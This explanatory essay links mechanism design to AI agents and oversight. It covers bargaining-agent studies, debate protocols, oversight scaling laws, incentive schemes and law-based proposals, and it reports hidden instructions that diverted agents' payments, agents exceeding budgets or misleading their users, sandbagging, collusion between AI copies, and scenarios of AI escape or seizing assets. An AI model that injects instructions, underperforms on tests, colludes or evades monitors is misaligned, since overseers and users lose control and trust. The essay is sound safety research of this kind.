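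Quadratic funding, which Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, uses a central pot to top up donations to shared projects. If person $i$ gives $c_i$, the project receives

$$F=\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2.$$

Let $V_i(F)$ be the project's value to her. She keeps giving until another unit of her own money brings her exactly one unit of benefit, which happens when

$$V_i'(F)\cdot\frac{\sum_j\sqrt{c_j}}{\sqrt{c_i}}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_i'(F)=\frac{\sqrt{c_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{c_j}}.$$

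The right-hand sides sum to 1 across all donors, so the last unit spent is worth exactly one unit to the donors together. This is the condition for efficient funding. The result holds in equilibrium, since each donor's best donation depends on what the others give. It leaves out the cost of raising money for the pot.

Ruth's project receives 100 if she gives it 100 under one name, but 10,000 if she gives 1 under each of a hundred names, with the extra 9,900 coming from the pot. Identity checks prevent this, but she can still pay 99 real people slightly more than 1 each to donate 1. Organisers can encrypt donations and votes so that nobody can prove to a briber what they did, though somebody must hold the key. They can also reduce the top-up for people who often support the same projects, which penalises genuine communities as well as colluding groups.

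Buterin, quoted in *Put Humans Over AI in Crypto Governance*, expects that if an AI model allocates the money, applicants will fill their proposals with text that tricks it into paying them. He would instead let anyone submit models and have human juries evaluate the results.

### Advertising auctions

Exchanges that sell ad space on web pages used second-price auctions for years, then mostly switched to first-price. Google's exchange completed its switch in 2019. Exchanges switched partly because websites had begun to offer the same space through several exchanges at once. Suppose one exchange has bids of 10 and 4, and another has bids of 6 and 5. If each runs a second-price auction and passes its price on, the website compares 4 with 5 and sells to the bidder who offered 6, although another bidder was willing to pay 10. Advertisers also had no good way to verify the second price, which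 is the problem behind Akbarpour and Li's trilemma.

Advertisers now use software to predict how far below their values to bid, so better prediction earns money again, as it did for Ruth when she could foresee Ines's bid.

Automated bidding weakens truthfulness even in second-price auctions. Many advertisers now give a program a goal, such as winning as many customers as possible at an average cost of at most 10. Suppose two auctions each bring one customer, and the highest rival bids are 4 and 14. Someone who values a customer at 10 and wants profit should win only the first. The program can win both at an average cost of 9, so it bids more than 10 in the second. Vickrey's proof doesn't cover a bidder with this goal. In 2019 Gagan Aggarwal, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru and Aranyak Mehta showed that second-price auctions between such programs still guarantee at least half of the highest possible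 value in equilibrium.

An advertiser who tells the program her true goal may still do worse than if she had misreported it. Yeganeh Alimohammadi, Mehta and Andrés Perlroth proved in 2023 that under both first-price and second-price rules, an advertiser can sometimes gain by misstating her budget or target. The company that runs the auction often supplies the program too. To measure what she loses by being truthful, an advertiser can randomly divide similar regions between two campaigns with different stated targets.

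### What weaker agents lose when they bargain

In the bicycle example, only a posted price made honesty a dominant strategy for both buyer and seller. Agents that haggle have no such strategy, so the result depends on how well each judges and responds to the other.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulates a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, talk to the businesses' agents and pay. A customer gains the value of her order minus the price, and the order is worth nothing to her if any dish or amenity she asked for is missing. When the search returned the three best matches, the stronger models came close to the best possible outcome. With a realistic search, lengthening the list from three results to a hundred cut customers' gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

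The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, and seldom chose the third. Bansal and colleagues reported that businesses that answered first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones, the largest effect they measured. Some businesses' descriptions contained false awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulations, but hidden instructions often diverted every payment that GPT-4o and two smaller models made. These models are all at least a year old, and none could learn from earlier purchases.

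*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured what a weaker agent costs its owner. Agents negotiated prices for real cars, electronics and houses, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Compared with a baseline in which DeepSeek-R1 acted for both sides, replacing the buyer's agent with one of three weaker models raised the price by 1 to 2 per cent, and replacing the seller's agent lowered it by 7 to 14 per cent. The seller's profit falls by a larger percentage than the price, because the seller's costs stay the same. If an item costs the seller 80 per cent of the original price, a 14 per cent price cut removes 70 per cent of the profit.

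Some agents broke explicit limits. Qwen2.5-7B did so most often, going over the buyer's budget in 12 per cent of cases and selling below cost in 8 per cent. Several agents told the seller how much they could spend, then paid more than the list price.

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded real belongings without consulting them. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, and in two of the four it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

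For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Using Haiku, the weaker agent, therefore cost a seller or buyer about an eighth of the average price of $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when the seller used Opus and $38 when the seller used Haiku.

The owners mostly didn't notice the loss. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic could measure the loss because it ran the market several times with different agents, while an ordinary owner sees only one price. This was a pilot among colleagues who volunteered, and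 companies bargaining with strangers may exploit weak agents more.

In Liang and Xu's later experiment, which covered 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, the weakest tier of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, the middle tier in 0.6 per cent and the strongest in none. But a stronger model did not always get the larger share. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. The strongest Qwen kept only 27 per cent of the gains as a seller against other companies' best models. Someone who chooses a model only by its general ability can therefore still end up with a poor bargainer.

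### Whether equal agents would close the gap

Giving everybody the same model would remove the differences Anthropic measured, but others would remain. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) had people write instructions for agents that bargained for them. The results depended on who had written the instructions, and varied at least as much as when people bargained in person. Anthropic found no significant effect from telling agents to be aggressive, but instructions can differ in other ways.

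An agent's earnings also depend on how much its user advises it. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, put the same model on both sides of each game and let a simulated user advise one side, which earned 13.7 per cent more on average. A user who talked to the agent only at the start gained 7 per cent, and one who replied "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing. Advising an agent does not guarantee its honesty, since agents misled or pressured their own users in 14.3 per cent of games.

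In Liang and Xu's experiment, the patience written into the agents' instructions explained 90 per cent of the variation that the design could account for in how they divided the gains. Either owner can change that setting for free. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that choosing an agent is itself a game. In their invented example, both owners choose cheap models, one adds a tool that improves its bargaining position, and each ends with 3.90. With better models and no tool, they would have had 3.91 and 4.23. If a platform bans the tool, they still choose cheap models but get 4.62 and 3.85, which raises the total but leaves the owner who lost the tool slightly worse off.

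*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies, a basic agent for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. A merchant with a strong agent has little reason to accept such credentials. Even if all agents were equally capable, some people could have more of them, which *Agentic Inequality* (2025) counts as a separate source of advantage. Someone with a thousand agents can approach a thousand sellers. Owners cannot avoid the disadvantage by negotiating in person either, since GPT-5 already matches or beats trained business students, according to *PieArena* (2026).

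Equal agents may also strike poor deals. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude reached agreements that were both efficient and fairly even in only about 8 per cent of 160 tasks.

Owners can get more protection from limits that the agent can't override. A payment system that refuses any sum above the budget would have stopped Qwen2.5-7B's overspending, and Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. Such limits prevent the worst deals, but a strong agent can still take nearly everything above them.

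To protect the rest, a platform has to replace haggling with a rule. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that current standards let agents reach a resource, pay for it and prove who they are, but don't decide who gets it when several want it. A second-price auction would decide this and give a weak agent a dominant strategy, if the agent knows how much its owner values the resource and the operator is honest. A posted price does the same for one buyer and one seller, but it prevents some worthwhile trades, and somebody has to choose the price.

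## Judging proposals for overseeing and contracting with more capable AI

The owner of a weak bargaining agent can protect herself with a budget limit or a posted price. But someone who relies on a more capable AI system can't check its work directly and may one day be unable to enforce a limit on it. Researchers, lawyers and developers have proposed several institutions to address these problems.

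| Proposal | Promise | Weakest condition | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AIs | A limited judge picks the right answer | The debater on the side of the truth can find the flaw in any false argument | Judges do worse on questions with known answers as debaters improve |
| Oversight in steps | Each trusted AI keeps a slightly stronger one in check | The overseer succeeds at nearly every step | More planted faults get past the overseer with each new model |
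| Permissions that depend on tests | An AI gains nothing by hiding its ability | The designer knows how ability and aims go together | Brief retraining brings out abilities that the tests missed |
| Scoring AIs against one another | Each AI reports honestly | The designer knows what each AI believes, and they don't collude | The AIs agree more often but do worse on spot checks |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | The AI's effects stay within stated limits | The mathematical model covers everything that matters | Measurements fall outside the range the model allows |
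| Contract and property law | Stronger AIs trade with people instead of taking from them | Breaking the law costs an AI more than it gains | AIs move assets out of the courts' reach |
| Accord and audit law for developers | Companies follow their safety procedures | Outsiders can find violations and punish them | Auditors lose access, or incidents become public through somebody else |

### What the debate theorem promises

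In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the scheme in *AI safety via debate* (2018). To analyse it, they replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. On its own, such a judge can solve the problems in P. If one AI gives it evidence to check, it can solve those in NP. They proved that with optimal play in a debate of polynomial length, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the much larger class that interactive proofs also cover.

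Counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob objects, so she has to split her claim between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second half, and she says there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. After he disputes 13 to 16 and then 15 to 16, she is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge checks only that last claim. For all the numbers up to $10^{100}$, Bob would need to make just 333 choices.

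But to dispute the right half each time, Bob must know the true count in each half, and nobody can count the primes up to $10^{100}$ exactly. If he disputes the wrong half even once, everything Alice still has to defend is true, and she wins. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out that the original proposal assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The theorem is therefore a claim about the equilibrium between two players who both play optimally in a contest only one can win. The verifier in an interactive proof can protect herself from a single prover with her own coin tosses, but the judge in a debate relies on Bob, who has to be as capable as Alice and want to beat her. If Bob and Alice are copies of one program with a common aim, he may prefer to let her win.

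### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob may know that Alice is wrong without knowing where. Suppose he has learned from a reliable table that there are six primes up to 16, but not how they are spread out. Alice's counts of four and three for the two halves of that range add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob has to guess which, and then make three more guesses to reach the false claim. His chance of reaching it is 1/16, and with 333 guesses it would be practically zero.

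Beth Barnes and Christiano identified this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes it as a long, complicated argument for a wrong answer, to which the other debater has no short rebuttal. The dishonest debater doesn't have to know where the flaw is either. A judge who ruled against every long argument would also reject honest ones, since some true answers need long arguments.

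Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras drop the assumption of unlimited computing in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They prove that the honest debater can win with little more computation than solving the problem alone would take, even against an opponent that uses far more. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. For example, two AIs could debate a whole legal contract while a person reads only a few sentences. The results also cover human judgements that vary at random, and the main theorem for that case has a Lean proof.

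These theorems assume that the problem has a step-by-step solution that the honest debater can carry out. Bob can then recompute Alice's steps and point to the first wrong one. If he recognises the right answer by trained intuition but can't break it into steps, the theorems don't help him.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice can then challenge an estimate she thinks is wrong. The protocol also requires her argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in these probabilities must not change the conclusion.

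Suppose Alice's argument has 100 independent steps and fails if any of them is wrong. The whole argument is 90 per cent likely to hold if each step is 99.9 per cent likely to be right, but only 37 per cent likely if each is 99 per cent likely. Nobody can reliably tell 99 per cent from 99.9, so the argument is unstable. If Alice instead offers 100 independent tests, of which only half need to succeed, it hardly matters whether each has a 79 or an 80 per cent chance of succeeding.

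Under the theorem, an honest prover always wins if it can divide the problem into solvable parts in a stable way. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even one whose argument is obfuscated, using about as much computation as the prover does. The protocol therefore rejects correct answers when the prover has only an unstable argument for them, which makes the system less useful but protects it against lies. Because the estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, the guarantee covers a weak judge but does not extend to an estimator much weaker than the prover.

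*How to Avoid Debate* removes the second AI, so there is no opponent to collude with. It extends single-prover interactive proofs to computations that consult an outside source of answers, such as a person's judgement. The method still requires those answers to be right.

### What judges do with real debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 debaters argue about obscure technical subjects. They ran five experiments with 507 people and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after). Debate did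 better, but judges were still only 7.6 percentage points more accurate than if they had guessed. A weighted vote of several people was right 65.3 per cent of the time.

Weaker AI judges benefited less reliably. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. Panels of AI judges of any size didn't significantly improve on this. When the members were all alike, correct minorities abandoned their answer more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs.

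A judge who keeps making the same mistake is worse than one who errs at random, because debaters can learn to exploit the mistake. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wells and colleagues, where debate training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They also cite the first evidence, from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, that such training makes models cheat less for reward than a standard method does. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports using debate to decide which of a stronger model's answers to reward.

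The best format seems to depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. With the weakest judges, this beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average, but with two stronger groups of judges it did worse than debate, by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent. Weak judges seem to find it easier to follow an agreement reached step by step than to choose between two sophisticated opponents. But cooperative advisers may agree on something false, and nobody then has a reason to expose it.

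### Oversight as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the gap in ability. They treated it as a game between a Guard and a stronger "Houdini" who tries to get past it, and gave both Elo ratings, as in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is $E_G$ and Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

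They then related each model's rating in the games to its general ability, as measured by the public Chatbot Arena rankings. The table gives their estimates for a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the debater who is right | 51.7% |
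| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who tosses a coin succeeds half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. At this gap, the judge does less than two percentage points better than a coin toss. More encouragingly, in most of the debate tests, more capable judges did better, while stronger debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis did not get better at hiding their changes to programs, but they still improved faster than Guards, mainly because more of the altered programs worked.

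These estimates already allow for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Whether steps help depends on how much the game favours the overseer. Suppose a Guard has an 800-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game. Against a Houdini 800 points stronger, the Guard wins half the time. If that gap is split into four steps of 200 points, each Guard wins 97 per cent of the time, and all four win 88 per cent of the time. If the Guard has no built-in advantage, splitting the gap lowers the chance of success. A single step of 400 points succeeds 9 per cent of the time, while the chance that two steps of 200 points both succeed is only 6 per cent.

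Engels and colleagues studied models from 2025 or earlier, told them to play an adversary, and assumed the steps are independent. If each Guard learned from its predecessor, the Guards may share blind spots, and a Houdini could then get past all of them with one trick.

### Paying an AI whose aims and abilities are unknown

Mechanism designers start from incentives instead of arguments. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study an AI whose type includes its aims, abilities and knowledge, none of which the designer knows for certain. She can reward or forbid actions, and she can make the rewards depend on what the AI reveals beforehand, for example in a test. The AI can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't fake an ability it lacks.

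The paper's first result is a version of the revelation principle. Whatever a designer can achieve in equilibrium through tests, interviews or trial periods, she can also achieve by asking the AI for its type and recommending what to do. For this to work, the AI must do best by answering honestly and then obeying. Ruling out lies and disobedience separately isn't enough, because an AI could pretend to be weak, receive looser permissions and then ignore the recommendation. The principle guarantees only that the intended outcome is one equilibrium, and the paper leaves preventing collusion to later work.

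Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on tests. In one example, which can be read as setting a spending limit, the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars. The AI will learn the right amount but wants to spend $b$ dollars more. If it can handle any purchase, the best limit is $100-b$. With $b=30$, a limit of 70 restricts the AI whenever the right amount is above 40, and the right amount then averages 70.

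Suppose more capable AIs are also more biased toward overspending. An AI that can handle purchases up to 80 dollars has a bias of 22 dollars, so the designer's best limit for it is 78 dollars. One that can handle purchases up to 100 dollars has a bias of 30 dollars, so the best limit for it is 70 dollars. The second AI will fail the harder tests on purpose to get the higher limit. The tests are therefore useless to the designer, who can do no better than set one limit for every AI.

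If more capable AIs are less biased, the tests work perfectly. Suppose one AI can handle 80 dollars and wants to overspend by 18, while another can handle 100 and wants to overspend by 10. The best spending limits for them are 80 and 90 dollars. The stronger AI has no reason to hide its ability because showing it earns the higher limit, and the weaker AI can't pass the harder tests.

The example assumes a known relation between ability and bias, so the designer has to know in advance which case she is in. The assumption that AIs can't fake ability may also be false. An AI that gets the answers beforehand can pass a test it should fail, and in the second case passing would raise its limit.

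### Using one AI to discipline another

With several AIs, the designer can score each one's report against the others', as in peer prediction. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, two AIs each have type H or L. Half the time both are H, and the rest of the time one is H and the other L, chosen at random. An H therefore believes the other is H with probability 2/3, while an L knows the other is H. The person wants both AIs to take action 1 when both are H and action 0 otherwise, but the AIs always prefer action 1. The designer uses the AIs' beliefs about each other to set the scores.

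| An AI reports | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other AI is honest, an H expects a score of 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from lying. An L gets 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. The designer subtracts whatever the AI would gain from the action itself, forbids every other action, and multiplies the scores by a number large enough to make honesty worthwhile. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can produce any behaviour the AIs are capable of, if different types have different beliefs about the others.

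The scheme resembles the side bets that Crémer and McLean used to extract bidders' full surplus, and it is fragile for the same reason. If an H finds out that the other AI is also H, it scores 1 by claiming to be L and only 7/9 by telling the truth. An H prefers to lie whenever it believes the probability that the other is H exceeds 5/6. So an AI that predicts its counterpart well has a reason to deceive the designer.

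Copies with a common aim break the scheme in another way. If both always report H, their combined score is 14/9. Honest reports earn the same total when both are H, but only 10/9 when one is L. The copies therefore always report H and take action 1, which is wrong half the time. Two separate AIs couldn't sustain this, because one that is L would earn more for itself by reporting L.

In another of the paper's examples, the designer ties each AI's reward to the gap between the two AIs' actions. If one is biased toward overspending by 10 dollars and the other toward underspending by 10, she can make each error as small as she likes. But she has to know how the biases are related, and they must be in opposite directions, whereas two copies of one model are more likely to share a bias.

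A weak AI can also monitor a stronger one. Suppose the monitor sees exactly how biased the strong AI is, but wants it to overspend by 10 dollars. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in dollars under three levels of authority.

| The monitor may | Strong AI has no bias | Strong AI wants to overspend by 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject the strong AI | 0 | 30 |
| Choose which amounts to allow | 5 | 25 |
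| Set the strong AI's rewards | 10 | 10 |

Giving the monitor more power helps when the strong AI is badly biased but hurts otherwise, because the monitor pursues its own aim.

Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu of rewards from which even a biased monitor picks the right one. Each option cancels a particular bias in the strong AI. If the monitor picks an option for the wrong bias, the reward sometimes tempts the strong AI into an extreme action that the monitor dislikes even more than honest behaviour. The designer needs to know only the largest bias the monitor might have. However, the monitor's honest mistakes have the same effect. If it misjudges the strong AI's bias by 5 dollars, the AI takes an extreme action in 5 per cent of cases, such as spending 160 dollars when the right amount never exceeds 100.

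| Scheme | What the designer must know | Must the AIs be separate? | What she must enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions that depend on tests | How bias changes with ability | Only one AI takes part | The spending limit |
| Peer scores | Each type's beliefs about the others | Yes | Very large rewards and bans on other actions |
| Rewards tied to the gap between actions | How the AIs' biases are related | Yes | Rewards |
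| Menu for a biased monitor | A bound on the monitor's bias | Yes, the monitor must not side with the strong AI | Rewards and bans on most actions |

All four schemes need enforcement. Bergemann and colleagues note that rewards for AIs may cost nothing and have no upper limit, which is true when the reward is a number in a training program. But a large number motivates an AI only if the AI cares about it, and a ban works only if the AI can't get around it.

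The model also covers only one round. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends it to AIs whose aims and abilities change and whose behaviour today affects their permissions tomorrow. The designer can then use future permissions as a reward. But Tian assumes that the designer commits to the rules in advance. If the designer can rewrite them after seeing how the AI behaves, the AI has a reason to behave well only until it gets the permissions it wants.

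### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal verification from code to the effects of an AI's actions. This requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. As with proofs about code, the verifier can be much weaker than the AI, and the AI's aims don't matter as long as the proof covers everything it can do.

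For example, an AI might control an office's heating and have to keep the temperature at 15 degrees or above. It checks every half hour and turns the heating on below 16 degrees. In the world model, the room loses at most 2 degrees an hour and the heating can add 3. The room can therefore cool by at most 1 degree between checks, so the temperature never falls below 15. If somebody opens a window and the room loses 5 degrees an hour, it can reach 13.5 degrees before the next check, even though the proof is still correct.

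In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols and that no model comes close to covering the situations people most want to control. Proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a far better model of the human body than biologists have, along with detailed data about actual people. A proof about a machine applies to a particular device only if somebody keeps inspecting that device. Dickson also doubts that AI will supply the missing models and data soon.

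Nora Ammann and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal with others, have answered such criticism. Defenders of the approach reply that it promised only guarantees relative to a model, not certainty about the world. The model can include uncertainty and err on the side of caution. Engineers already certify aircraft and power stations without modelling every atom. In the office, a cautious model would allow for an open window. No proof would then be possible unless the owners installed a stronger heater or locked the window.

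That reply works for a heating system or a power grid, where a designer can assume the worst about everything she doesn't know and still prove useful things. The same caution would forbid nearly every proposed drug. Dickson's objection also becomes more serious when the AI looks for gaps in the model. People who open a window by chance cause trouble only occasionally, but an AI trying to keep a room cold can persuade somebody to open the window every day.

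### Why a stronger party might keep a contract

Economists and lawyers have suggested relying on law instead of making AIs want the right things. Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should care less about whether future machines share their values than about whether the machines obey the law. Similarly, someone choosing a country to retire to mostly needs its inhabitants to respect her property. He thinks people could prosper even when machines are far more capable, if the machines keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people.

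Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future* by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, applies the idea to a world of many AIs. It argues that people need not worry about what an AI wants as long as the AI can get it only through voluntary exchange. To prevent any one AI from dominating, people should give each no more power than its job requires and set AIs to check one another, much as the US Constitution does with institutions. People might still have something to trade even when AIs are better at everything, since both sides can gain if each specialises in what it does relatively well.

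In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI without these rights can lose everything whenever its owners choose, so it has little reason to cooperate, and people who fear it have a reason to strike first. Contracts would let both sides start with small trades, giving each a growing stake in peace.

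The usual objection is that a party able to defeat enforcement need not keep its promises. Suppose lawful trade is worth $V$ to an AI over the long run, and breaking the law to seize what it wants would gain it $S$ with probability $p$ and otherwise cost it $L$. It keeps to the law if

$$V\;\ge\;pS-(1-p)L.$$

With $S=100$ and $L=200$, an AI that has no rights and nothing to gain from trade breaks the law once its chance of success, $p$, exceeds 67 per cent. This threshold rises to 73 per cent if trade is worth 20 and to 93 per cent if trade is worth 80, so Salib and Goldstein's proposal can help before AIs are overwhelmingly strong. Once $p$ reaches 1, the penalty no longer matters, and the AI obeys only if trade is worth as much as everything it could take. Comparative advantage doesn't ensure this, because it only makes trading better than not trading, and an AI might gain more by taking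 the land and energy that people use.

On Hanson's argument, robbing people could also weaken the law that AIs rely on among themselves. If it would, and that law is worth 80 to the AI, then trade worth 20 is enough even when $p=1$. But the AIs might agree to respect one another's property and not people's. *Welcome New Players* warns that AIs could out-cooperate humans, because AIs that can inspect one another's code may be able to make binding promises in situations where people can't. That ability would help them reach such an agreement.

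The chapter also concedes that voluntary cooperation may collapse if a single entity becomes nearly as large as the rest of the world. To judge how close that is, people would have to look at who controls the AIs and whether the AIs ever act against one another. Counting them wouldn't show this, because a million copies with a common aim may act as one.

### Commitments among developers

For now, the parties that have to keep promises are mostly companies, which courts can still punish. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that breaks it risks its reputation and perhaps the government's goodwill, but one that keeps it may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Keeping the accord can therefore be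 an equilibrium only if the companies expect one another to keep it and can tell when one has broken it.

Illinois has an audit law, so the state can require audits that the accord only requests. Either kind of audit can show whether a company ran its tests and acted on the results, but not whether the model did its best on them, so an AI that hides its ability from its developer will usually hide it from the auditor too. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. A government could remove that reason by assigning the auditors itself, but it would need officials who can judge whether the auditors are competent.
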